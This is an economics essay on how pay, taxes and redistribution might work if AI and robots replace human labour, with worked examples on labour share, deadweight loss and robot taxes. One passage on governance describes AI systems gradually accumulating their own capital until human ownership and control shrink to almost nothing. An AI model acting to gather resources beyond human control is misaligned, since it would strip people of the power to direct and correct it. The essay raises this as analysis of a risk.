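# Whose incentives matter once machines do the work: pay, taxes and support when human labour is automated

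## What the question means and where the economy stands

Every modern state takes part of what people earn and passes it on as pensions, benefits and public services. If taxes leave people too little of their pay, some work less, and if support is generous to anyone without a job, some stop looking for one. Governments need most adults to keep working, so they tax and share out less than they otherwise might.

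AI and robotics could lead to a *post-labour economy*, in which machines produce nearly everything and wages are a very small part of income. The machines would be robots, computers and the AI software that runs on them, owned directly or through shares in firms. Some economists expect that the need to keep people working would no longer limit how much income can be shared. Others reply that the economy would then depend on a few owners continuing to invest, so sharing would still be limited by the need to preserve their incentives.

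### What pay and profit are for

In economics, an incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another and so changes what people choose. Overtime pay is an incentive to stay late at work, but a gift that people receive whatever they do is not an incentive.

Employers pay workers partly because work takes time and energy, and much of it is dull. Few people would clean offices at five in the morning for nothing. Employers also can't fully observe ability or effort. A manager can count the parcels a driver delivers but can't easily tell a gifted driver who is coasting from an ordinary one who is trying hard, so firms tie pay and promotion to results and hope that results reflect effort. Tax offices have the same problem. They see what people earn but not what they could have earned, so they can't tax more able people more heavily without also taxing anyone who works extra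 hours.

Owners, by contrast, earn income for saving, bearing risk and placing capital well. Somebody who buys a bread oven gives up a holiday or a new car, may lose the money if the bakery fails, and has to choose an oven that bakers want over a machine that nobody will use. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), puts the price of waiting to spend the money alone at perhaps 3–5% a year. Capital income must also cover wear and tear. If a machine adds 100 dollars to output and loses 10 dollars of its value in the process, the net gain is 90 dollars.

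A few terms sort these payments.

- The *labour share* and the *capital share* are the parts of national income that go to workers for their work and to owners for the use of their assets. A bakery that has 100 left after buying flour and power, and pays its bakers 60 of it, has a labour share of 60% and a capital share of 40%.
- The *normal return* is the return, allowing for risk, that an owner must expect in order to make an investment. If people will put 1,000 into an oven only when they expect 60 a year after wear and tear, the normal return is 6%.
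- *Rent* is any return above what was needed to bring the investment or activity about, and has nothing special to do with housing. If owners would have bought that oven for an expected 60 a year and can count on 150, then 90 of it is rent. Workers can receive rent too: a footballer who would have played for 50,000 and gets a million collects 950,000 of it.
- *Responsiveness*, or elasticity, is the percentage change in work, saving or investment when the reward kept after tax changes by 1%. Suppose a tax goes up from 20% to 28%. A worker now keeps 72 out of every 100 instead of 80, which is 10% less, and with a responsiveness of 0.3 will work about 3% less.

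### When the labour share would fall towards zero

Better machines do not lower the labour share by themselves. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why using the example of hammers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. As hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less, and wages rise because workers become scarce relative to hammers. If owners keep adding hammers, their total income from them eventually falls.

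Economists measure how readily firms substitute equipment for labour with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase equipment per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of equipment. In an example of Albrecht's, wages rise 10% and firms use 20% more equipment relative to labour, so σ is 2. In a competitive economy, a 1% increase in equipment per worker changes the ratio of capital income to labour income by roughly (1 − 1/σ)%. More equipment per worker therefore raises the labour share if σ is below 1 and lowers it if σ is above 1. For example, 10% more equipment per worker cuts the ratio of capital income to labour income by about 10% if σ is 0.5, and raises it by about 5% if σ is 2.

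Trammell and Patel think the economy has so far been on the low side of that line. They disagree with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that accumulation by the rich had long been pushing up the capital share. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, as one would expect if labour were scarce. Growth in the richest countries has also been roughly steady for centuries, whereas it should have sped up if machines could multiply without workers.

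They forecast that AI will let machines fully replace human labour. Once robots and computers can do every job, including building more robots, extra machines no longer need workers alongside them, so they stay useful however many there are. The share of income going to their owners then climbs towards 100%. This result depends on machines replacing labour. If AI only makes workers far more productive while some valued goods still need a person, Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could even rise, since people would spend more and more of their money on whatever remained scarce. They don't say when full replacement will happen, and their case that it will happen at all rests mostly on how valuable it would be. That is a good reason to expect firms to attempt it, but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed.

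Albrecht finds it plausible that labour's share of income will fall, but doubts that it will reach zero. He describes two ways it could. In the first, machines become perfect substitutes for people, and no task remains in which a person has a comparative advantage. Even then, wages could stay above zero, because a person could charge up to the cost of a machine that does the same job, though that cost might be tiny. In the second, people still earn something, but the stock of machines grows without end and capital income dwarfs theirs. This requires a σ above 1 and a return on additional machines that always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require, however large the stock becomes. Scarce land or energy would break the second condition, and so would customers who put little value on the trillionth chip. Fast progress also makes it harder to meet, because new models reduce the value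 of existing hardware and investors want compensation for the loss.

So Albrecht calls a labour share of zero a "knife-edge" and points to a middle case that Trammell and Patel pass over, in which the capital share rises to 50%, 60% or even 70% and settles there. He thinks even an economy on its way to the extreme would spend a lot of time in that middle range, where workers still matter. This seems right as an objection to a labour share of zero, but it is a weaker objection to a very low one. The argument doesn't show that the labour share would stop falling at 30%. Where it stops depends on σ and on how quickly returns fall as machines multiply, and nobody can yet measure either for a heavily automated economy.

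The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, doubts that AI will reduce labour's share of income at all. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from May 2026, bases this view on the historical record, in which displaced workers moved into new occupations in every earlier wave of technology and the US labour share stayed largely between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. ITIF also calculates that, starting from 57%, the share would have to fall to roughly 52% within a single year for tax revenue to drop below its starting level, and to about 21% by the tenth year for revenue to still be below that level, because economic growth enlarges the tax base.

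That sum is less comforting than it looks. With a stable labour share, revenue in the model grows from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion in one year, a rate of about 4% that must include inflation. A government still collecting $4.7 trillion in year ten would therefore be a good deal poorer relative to prices and to the rest of the economy. However, ITIF leaves out any extra tax on the owners' growing income, which would raise revenue. Trammell and Patel accept most of the historical record, but they say it comes from machines that needed people to operate them, and that the next machines won't. Signs that machines have begun to replace people across the board could settle this disagreement, which more history of the same kind can't do.

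### The figures for late 2026

The American labour share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series, which begins in 1947, measures pay and benefits as a share of the value that nonfarm businesses add (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

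Workers' share has also fallen on a measure that covers the whole economy. Employee compensation fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter. The 49.6% figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 52.8%, because the two measures are defined differently. Owners don't receive all of the other half. Some of it replaces worn-out equipment, and some goes to the government as taxes on production.

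It is hard to say how much of this AI has caused. Labour's share in the business sector held between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to figures in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank. The slide therefore began long before AI could do much office work. The immediate cause of the latest drop is that output has grown faster than wages, as Reuters reported in *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026). That would happen if machines were replacing people, but also if firms had gained more power over prices or pay. There is little sign of a break in productivity growth, which was a respectable but ordinary 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

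Most American adults still have jobs. In November 2026, 59.3% of the population aged 16 and over were employed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000, and that unemployment fell to 4.0% only because people left the workforce, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly wages rose 3% over twelve months, while prices rose 3.7%. One economist quoted by Rainey saw all this as a sign of full employment, with too few people left to hire. Retirement and lower immigration would also shrink the workforce, so the decline is not in itself evidence of automation. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

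In Barr's summary, AI has so far caused "relatively little displacement" and there is some evidence that it is adding jobs, though it may already be replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

Projections of the labour share depend heavily on the period used. The business-sector labour share has fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would take more than a century to reach 5%. It fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, and if that continued every quarter, it would reach 5% in about thirteen years. The shorter estimate deserves little weight because quarterly figures are volatile and often revised, but the longer one assumes that technology in the coming decades will resemble that of the last two. No country has a post-labour economy. In 2026 the economy still runs on human work, though a shrinking share of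 its income goes to workers.

### An example economy

The stakes are easier to calculate in a small invented economy of 1,000 people. It produces 100,000 per head each year, or 100 million in all, after replacing worn-out machines. Ten people own 90% of the machines, and the other 990 own the remaining 10% in equal parts. Everybody earns the same wage. Automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 5%. There are no taxes or benefits yet.

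| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Total wages | 60 million | 5 million |
| Total income from machines | 40 million | 95 million |
| Income of each of the ten main owners | 3.66 million | about 8.56 million |
| Income of each of the other 990 | about 64,000 | about 14,600 |
| Part of all income going to the ten | 37% | 86% |

Both columns use the same output so that only its distribution changes. Real automation would presumably raise output, perhaps by a lot. With the shares in the right-hand column, output would have to grow about 4.4 times for the 990 to regain their original incomes without redistribution. If automation stopped at the top of Albrecht's middle range, with a capital share of 70%, each of them would have about 37,000.

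Machine ownership in the example is about as unequal as share ownership in America already is. Economists summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Machine ownership in the example has a Gini of 0.89. Trammell and Patel put the Gini for all American wealth at 0.75, but much of what poorer households own is housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. For publicly traded shares they put the figure at well over 0.9, and 42% of Americans held no shares at all in 2022. The income inequality that results in the example has no precedent. The income Gini rises from 0.36 to 0.85, while the highest that Trammell and Patel report for any country in any year is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

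If output stayed at its old level, restoring the 990 to their old incomes would take a transfer of about 49 million a year. That is 57% of what the ten owners receive, and it would leave each of them with about 3.66 million, the same as before. In principle, then, nobody has to lose, but only if the owners keep replacing and adding machines while handing over more than half of their income.

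## Who has to be motivated when machines do the work

Automation shifts the state's concern in the example economy from whether a thousand people will keep going to work to whether ten owners will keep investing. Some writers expect the new concern to be much smaller.

### From a thousand workers to ten owners

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, start from how widely the ability to work is spread. They write that "everyone has exactly one brain", and people have to do their work in person. Some people are more skilled than others, but only within limits, whereas owners of capital can add to it indefinitely and leave it to their children. The rest of the argument follows in four steps.

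1. While output depends on human work, it depends on the effort of most adults, and each of them decides how much effort to make.
2. Rewards for work therefore have to reach nearly everyone, which limits both taxes and benefits.
3. A machine needs power and repairs, which cost money, but it doesn't run faster for a bonus or slow down when taxes rise.
4. Once machines do the work, only their owners need a reason to act, and there may be very few owners.

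In 2011, two bloggers argued about the last step. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, started the argument in May with a post on Econlib (2011) about a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson. Caplan forecast that cheap intelligent machines would push wages down to subsistence for both humans and robots, but that people would still live well because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Some of his readers asked who would own the robots.

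In ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, the progressive blogger Matt Yglesias replied that Caplan's forecast meant plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, much as Karl Marx had predicted. In that case, he said, Marx's remedy would be the right one. He thought it should be easy to divide the surplus fairly and peacefully if the robots were "really mere machines", but he expected a slave revolt if they could feel.

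In an answer reprinted in Bet On It's *Robots of the Future*, Caplan agreed that machines don't need incentives but argued that their owners still do. Owners who fear expropriation invest less and consume more, and they move their capital away if the threat looks serious. Over time, they also use their robots to find ways around the rules instead of raising production. Caplan thought that a transition to socialism could end in civil war. He also thought it unnecessary, because the economy would be so productive that even a token holding of assets would make anyone rich, and a little charity would provide for people who had none.

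Caplan is right that somebody still has to decide whether to build more machines. But he doesn't show how far investment would fall, and if it fell only slightly, Yglesias would be mostly right. Caplan's reassurance about token holdings is weaker. He accepts that a person with no assets ends up poor, and Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The 990 in the example economy have token holdings, but automation still leaves them far poorer unless output grows several times over.

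Trammell and Patel agree with Yglesias about work and with Caplan about saving. They argue that full automation should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts, mainly because the state would no longer have to let people keep much of what they earn to encourage hard work and enterprise. They add that people see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less just than inequality in pay. But they also expect a tax on capital to do much more damage than it does today, because lower saving would slow growth itself. Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) quotes the economist Tom Holden making the same point.

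These two claims can both be true, because one limit on sharing would loosen while another tightened. Whether sharing becomes easier overall depends on which decisions people would still make and how much a tax would change them.

### The decisions still in human hands

The economist Patrick Francois takes the optimistic argument furthest in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (2019). He says that successful capitalist economies protect property and tax inventors lightly so that people will come up with good ideas and carry them out. Once machines do all the inventing, and improve themselves without human help, that reason no longer applies. The state could then share out the owners' rents, or nationalise the machines, without reducing future growth. He would expect massive unrest if the state let the last generation of human inventors and investors keep everything.

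Nationalising the machines could still have an economic cost. A machine may design a better chip factory, but building it takes steel, power and machine time that could otherwise go into things people enjoy today. Nationalised machines would keep multiplying at the old rate only if the state set aside as much for investment as the previous owners had. Investors who expect to lose their machines as soon as the machines can improve themselves also have less reason to fund the research that makes this possible.

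So the argument works for invention once machines do the inventing. Trammell and Patel agree that the inventors and entrepreneurs in such an economy would themselves be capital, which owners could hold and pass down. But output would still depend on how much people save, where they invest, which risks they take, how they oversee the machines and how they govern.

Saving is the hardest of these to hand over to machines. AI could calculate how much an owner should save, perhaps better than the owner could, but unless somebody else holds the capital, the owner still has to agree to save that much and live on the rest.

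AI could much more easily choose the investments. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* recounts an argument that everyone will have roughly equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return, which would freeze the distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel also expect personal investing genius to stop mattering, though they point out that people with large fortunes could pay for more advice and get into private deals closed to small savers. On either view, rewarding people highly for picking good investments would no longer lead to better picks.

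Taxes could still affect what owners ask their advisers and machines to do. In *Dos Capital*, a critique of Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that robots might work just as hard under a heavy tax, but he expects whoever directs them to give them different goals. This is Caplan's worry about robots that look for ways round the rules. Better AI makes the problem worse, because the skills used to find good investments can also be used to find loopholes.

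AI might work out the odds that a new kind of power station will fail, but somebody still loses money if it does. The return people want for taking that risk depends on how much of their wealth is at stake. A public fund with a small stake in everything could therefore take risks that a single family would refuse, or would accept only for a high return.

Francois expects overseeing machines to occupy a great many people. Machines would keep pursuing the objectives people had given them, even after those objectives went out of date. He imagines a society that programs its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare, but by 2050 cares about animals as well. People would have to find out what the machines had been doing, explain it to citizens who may know little about machines, and change the objectives. Even assuming that safeguards against rogue machines already work, Francois expects this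 to take immense effort, most of all in societies where everyone has a say.

He doesn't discuss how to motivate these overseers. The problem of hidden effort would return on a smaller scale, because it is hard to tell an inspector who has checked a machine carefully from one who has only signed the form.

Francois argues that governing must stay with people "almost by definition". He cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule meeting a few mild conditions can always combine people's rankings into one consistent ranking. He concludes that there is no fixed social objective to hand to a machine, and that citizens have to keep revising what they want. This is a persuasive argument that people ought to decide, but it doesn't show that they will keep the power to do so, because a society could give it away by law, habit or accident.

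Growiec and colleagues describe how that might happen. Companies under pressure to gain market share let AI manage their proceeds, the AI accumulates capital of its own, and the human-owned part of the economy gradually shrinks to almost nothing. Human owners' incentives and human tax policy would then hardly matter. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of outcome is more likely than an orderly one in which people own everything. Rules on tax and support can only be designed for the case in which people stay in charge. In that case, saving and risk-bearing are the decisions that most clearly still need a willing owner.

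### Why ownership and control may concentrate

Market economies spread rewards widely partly because useful knowledge, like effort, is spread across many people. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge needed is local, such as which lorry is half-empty, what stock is left over, or which ice cream a customer likes. The people on the spot have to make the decisions, and they need a reason to make them well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that advanced AI would weaken this case by turning local know-how into data that a firm can copy and move, and by letting one headquarters process far more of that data.

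Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might run cafés. Each manager can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her own ovens can still earn something if talks with headquarters break down, so she gains more from this effort and puts in more of it. As long as only she can hold the local knowledge, the cafés and headquarters together do best if she owns the ovens.

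Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge, central ownership is certain to do better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which the value of a manager's effort is multiplied when headquarters runs the cafés together. α is the value of her effort when she works alone, divided by its value when she works with headquarters. If her effort is worth a fifth as much when she works alone, α is 0.2, and central ownership is certain to do better once running the cafés together raises the value of her effort by more than 60%.

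With many cafés, the result also depends on how many of them headquarters can keep track of. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is again 0.2. If headquarters can process information from only 50, λ has to be above about 2.4 before central ownership is certain to do better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, λ only has to be above about 1.2.

In this model, ownership is a way to motivate a manager. When AI can learn what she knows, the firm needs her effort less and has less reason to let her own anything. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of the firm, which explains the limits on firm size largely by the cost of informing, coordinating and motivating people. If the marginal cost of AI agents also falls as a firm uses more of them, production will tend to concentrate in a few large firms.

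The evidence so far comes from older technology. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Easier access to information probably helped the chains, but cheap imports and bigger car parks may have helped too, and neither example shows what would happen if AI could handle every decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, where signals take too long to travel, the law requires a responsible human, or people want a human.

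Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks AI could also have the opposite effect. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* points out that headquarters has plenty of its own know-how, for instance about marketing and supply chains, and that AI could make it available to a café owner. One person with AI might do work that used to take whole departments. The technology may also spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI.

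These are good reasons to expect more small businesses while people still run them. They are weaker in a post-labour economy, where an AI that made a café owner as capable as a head office could also run the café without her. Wide access to AI might not spread income either. Growiec and colleagues argue that once AI can do every essential task, the scarce input shifts from software to the computers and robots it runs on. Someone with an excellent AI model but no hardware would then earn very little.

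But central control doesn't have to mean concentrated income. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is about who controls the assets, and a firm that makes all its decisions centrally can still belong to millions of savers. At present, few firms come close to such broad ownership. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1%.

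### Few owners, large loss

The problem can be large even though it involves so few people, because its size depends on how much income they receive and how strongly they respond to tax.

The *deadweight loss* of a tax is the harm it does beyond the money it raises. Bakija (2011), in *The Taxable Income Elasticity and the Implications of Tax Evasion*, explains it with a worker who earns $10 an hour, or a dollar for every six minutes. A 30% tax leaves her 70 cents of that dollar, so she stops working once six minutes of free time are worth more than 70 cents to her. Suppose the next six minutes are worth 80 cents. She would have worked them for the full dollar, making everyone together 20 cents better off, but because of the tax she doesn't, and nobody gets the 20 cents.

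Adding up all the dollars that go unearned gives the total loss. On the first of them the loss is almost the full 30 cents, on the last it is close to zero, and on average it is half the tax rate. The amount that goes unearned is roughly e × t/(1 − t) × income, where t is the tax rate and e is responsiveness. Multiplying the two gives

loss = ½ × e × t²/(1 − t) × income.

The economist Martin Feldstein made this formula standard. In *Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax*, Feldstein (1999) applied it to hours of work and to all the other ways people reduce their taxable income, such as taking perks instead of pay.

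Suppose the example economy has a 40% tax on all income, with a responsiveness of 0.3 for workers and 0.5 for owners. Both responsiveness figures are illustrative; Feldstein used 1.04 for American taxpayers in general. At this tax rate, ½ × t²/(1 − t) is 0.133 for each unit of income, which is then multiplied by each group's responsiveness and income.

| | Share of income | Responsiveness | Loss as a share of output |
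|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before automation | 60% | 0.3 | 2.4% |
| Owners, before automation | 40% | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| Workers, after automation | 5% | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| Owners, after automation | 95% | 0.5 | 6.3% |

The loss from discouraging work nearly disappears, as Yglesias would expect. The total loss still rises from 5.1% to 6.5% of output, although the tax raises 40% of output in both cases. The ten main owners account for 5.7 of those 6.5 points. The loss doesn't depend on the number of owners, and would be the same if a thousand people shared the same machine income and responded in the same way.

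With these assumptions, automation raises the total loss because owners respond more than workers do. If owners' responsiveness were only 0.1, the total loss would fall from 2.9% of output to 1.5%. Yglesias and Caplan were in effect disagreeing about how responsive owners are, and neither offered an estimate.

The loss also rises faster than the tax rate. Restoring everyone else's income would take 57% of the ten owners' income, and raising the tax rate from 40% to 57% nearly triples the loss on each unit of income.

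The formula has a serious weakness when applied to owners, because Feldstein's analysis leaves out saving and postponed consumption, the choices that matter most for the stock of machines. If an investment isn't made this year, there are fewer machines in every later year too. A calculation for a single year can't capture that, so the 6.3% could be much too low.

Tax avoidance could make estimates of the waste caused by a tax too high. Chetty (2009), in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?*, shows that the standard formula can go wrong when people respond by hiding or sheltering income, because part of what this costs them may go to somebody else. Bakija gives the example of a person who spends 15 cents on hiding a dollar and risks another 5 cents in expected fines. Only the 15 cents are wasted, since the state receives the fines. Bakija also cites estimates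 for Russia in which the income tax wastes 13.1% of the revenue it raises if the whole cost of evasion is resources used up, but 3.9% if the whole cost is fines. Owners with good AI advisers might well hide income more readily than they cut investment, so it matters a great deal which of these responses an estimate has measured.

### What concentration adds

The formula also assumes that everyone treats the tax rate as fixed. A worker among a thousand has little choice. If she had left the example economy before automation, output would have fallen by her wage of 60,000, or 0.06%, and no government would have changed its tax rate to keep her. Each of the ten main owners has 9% of the machines. An owner who moved that share abroad after automation would reduce output by about 8.6% and, with a 40% tax, revenue by about 3.4 million a year.

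That gives the owner bargaining power. A government facing such a threat is better off offering this owner a 20% rate and collecting 1.7 million than insisting on 40% and collecting nothing. The other nine can then ask for the same terms, and if they all get them, revenue from the ten falls from about 34 million to 17 million even though no machine has moved. A responsiveness estimated from thousands of separate taxpayers would not predict this drop in revenue.

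The strength of the threat depends on what the owner can do with the machines. An owner who switched them off would lose about 5.1 million a year in after-tax income, which makes that threat hard to believe. Moving them would cost the owner much less if another country offered a lower tax rate. Control over a network gives further leverage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a headquarters can withhold access to everything it coordinates, whereas a local manager can withhold only her own assets. A company that ran most of a country's computing could likewise press its demands by threatening to withhold access, even if no single shareholder owned much of the company.

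The economy would also depend on a few people's judgement. When thousands of people decide how much to invest, one person's panic or bad idea makes little difference. If only ten people owned the machines, one owner who stopped adding machines and built palaces instead would slow the growth of the whole economy, whatever the tax rate. Spreading ownership would help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because a thousand small owners who took advice from the same few AI systems could all make the same mistake at once.

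Having only a few owners to tax gives the state some advantages. Tax inspectors can examine ten owners far more closely than a million, and ten owners can't easily pretend to be poor. But these advantages matter only while the government is willing to use them, and owners this rich could influence that too.

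## Taxing work and automation while people still earn wages

Workers pay most of the taxes for now, though a few owners may one day. About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Until machines do nearly all the work, governments will have to raise much of their money from wages, even as wages shrink as a share of income. They also have to decide whether to tax the machines that replace workers.

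### Why equality costs output

A tax on earnings can make incomes more equal, but it also leads people to work less. In 1971, the British economist James Mirrlees traced this trade-off to the tax office's inability to see people's earning power (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024, *AI, Automation and Taxation*).

Suppose one worker can earn 40 an hour and another 20, and both work 40 hours a week, so they earn 1,600 and 800. A government that knew their abilities could tax the first worker 400 a week, however much she worked, and give it to the second, leaving both with 1,200. To get the same result, a government that sees only earnings has to tax anyone who earns 1,600 by 400 and pay 400 to anyone who earns 800. The first worker can then cut her week to 20 hours, earn 800, collect the payment and still have 1,200. To keep her working full time, the government has to leave her with more than the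 second worker gets, so it can't make their incomes equal.

AI might loosen this limit. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments could in principle learn quite a bit about people's earning power, and that the limit may matter less once AI is very advanced. But if governments taxed earning power, a worker would owe tax on an estimate of what she could earn, even if the estimate was wrong or she preferred a job that paid less.

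### The most that a tax on wages can raise

Korinek and Lockwood also calculate the most revenue a flat wage tax can raise. Here t is the tax rate, α is the capital share and ε is the responsiveness of work.

1. Wages make up 1 − α of output, so the tax raises t(1 − α) of output.
2. People work less as the tax goes up. The amount of work is proportional to (1 − t)^ε.
3. Output falls by less than work does, because the machines are still there. It is proportional to work^(1 − α), so revenue is proportional to t(1 − t)^(ε(1 − α)).
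4. Revenue peaks when t = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying this rate by labour's share gives the maximum revenue as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

With ε at 0.5, the example economy gives these results.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share (α) | 40% | 95% |
| Tax rate that raises the most | 77% | 98% |
| Maximum revenue as a share of output | 46% | 4.9% |
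| Fall in output caused by the tax | 36% | 9% |
| Maximum revenue | about 30 million | about 4.4 million |

The 46% is a large share of a much smaller economy, because a 77% tax cuts the amount of work by more than half. After automation, even the highest possible revenue is less than a tenth of the 49 million needed to restore the 990 to their old incomes. The revenue would also do little to help them, because everybody in the example earns the same wage. If the government taxed those wages and paid the money out equally, each person would get their own tax back.

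Total taxes in the United States come to about 25% of GDP. With ε at 0.5, no tax on wages could raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%. Albrecht's middle range ends at almost the same point, with a capital share of 70%. The necessary tax rates would be hard to defend long before then.

The formula depends on several assumptions. Korinek and Lockwood hold the stock of machines and any consumption tax fixed. In the long run, owners would probably keep fewer machines if there were fewer people to work with them. If machines fell in proportion to work, the maximum would be 40% of output before automation and 3.3% after it. The model also uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which labour's share stays the same however many machines there are (σ is 1). The formula therefore shows what follows from a fall in labour's share but doesn't explain why it would fall. The model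 also assumes logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar matters less to people in proportion to what they already spend, and the savings rate stays constant. Finally, it assumes that ε is the same at every tax rate, which is hard to check because there is little experience of 98% taxes on ordinary wages.

None of this changes the main result, because a tax on wages can't raise more than the wages. But growth could soften it. If automation made output ten times as large, 4.9% of the new output would be slightly more than 46% of the old.

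### Workers' incentives in a half-automated economy

In Albrecht's middle range, 30–50% of income goes to workers, and output still depends on how much they work. By the deadweight-loss formula in the previous section, a 40% tax on wages causes a loss of about 1.2% of output when labour's share is 30%. That is half the loss before automation and six times the loss after it. Bastani and Waldenström warn that very progressive taxes and basic income could weaken the incentive to work. When they wrote, labour's share had been fairly stable in most rich countries from 1995 to 2021. The American share has since fallen to a record low, but their warning still applies as long as wages make up about a third of income or more.

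AI may also change which workers need the stronger incentive. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) study an economy with cognitive workers, manual workers, traditional machines and AI. Each person is permanently better at either cognitive or manual work, and the government has to prevent either kind of worker from passing as the other. Traditional machines raise cognitive pay relative to manual pay, while AI lowers it.

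Suppose the worker who earns 40 an hour does cognitive work and the one who earns 20 does manual work. The cognitive worker can earn the manual worker's weekly 800 in 20 hours. If AI lowers her pay to 25 an hour, she needs 32 hours, so working less and collecting support becomes less attractive. The government can then redistribute more. At this stage, the best policy in the model is to subsidise AI and tax traditional machines.

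If AI pushes cognitive pay down to 10 an hour, the manual worker becomes the one who pays for the support, and he can earn the cognitive worker's weekly 400 in just 20 hours. Any further fall in cognitive pay makes this easier. The best policy is now to tax AI and subsidise traditional machines and manual work. A basic income doesn't change these results, because everyone receives it whatever they do.

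Growiec and colleagues say the turning point comes when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. In their equations, however, nobody can switch jobs, and the turning point comes when manual workers would be tempted to earn as little as cognitive ones. Both descriptions suggest that manual work has come to pay better, so a government looking for the turning point should watch relative pay as well as job changes. The model gives no figure for the tax and no date. It also assumes that AI mainly lowers cognitive workers' pay, which would stop being true if robots became equally good at manual work.

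### The argument over robot taxes

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about robots. A tax on robots protects the wages of people who have already trained for routine jobs and can't easily start again. The tax should fall to zero as these workers retire, because younger workers can choose their occupations knowing what robots can do.

Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also find that concern about inequality justifies a tax on robots, but a small one, between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They show that the best tax may shrink as automation advances, even though inequality is growing. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), Thuemmel finds only a small gain from taxing robots in the United States, which becomes negligible as robots get cheaper.

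The case against these taxes rests on a theorem that Mirrlees and the American economist Peter Diamond proved in 1971. Under this theorem, a government with a full set of other taxes should leave production untaxed and tax what people finally buy or earn. Suppose a worker costs a bakery 100 and a machine could do the same work for 80. A tax of 30 on the machine raises its cost to 110, so the bakery keeps the worker and the tax raises no revenue. The bread then costs 20 more to make than it would without the tax.

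Korinek and Lockwood therefore treat taxes on robots and computing hardware as a fallback if the government can't tax consumption heavily enough. A shorter Brookings article on their framework compares a tax on computing power to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls a compute tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, though he accepts that it might suit someone who simply wants less AI.

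The theorem assumes the government has better tax tools than it does. If it could tax routine and other workers at different rates, it could help routine workers directly without taxing robots. But tax authorities can observe only income, so a robot tax can provide some of that help by changing wages before anyone pays income tax. Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that reaches the same conclusion about inventions. When redistribution is costly, a tax on labour-replacing technology can encourage firms to develop tools that help workers instead, but this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

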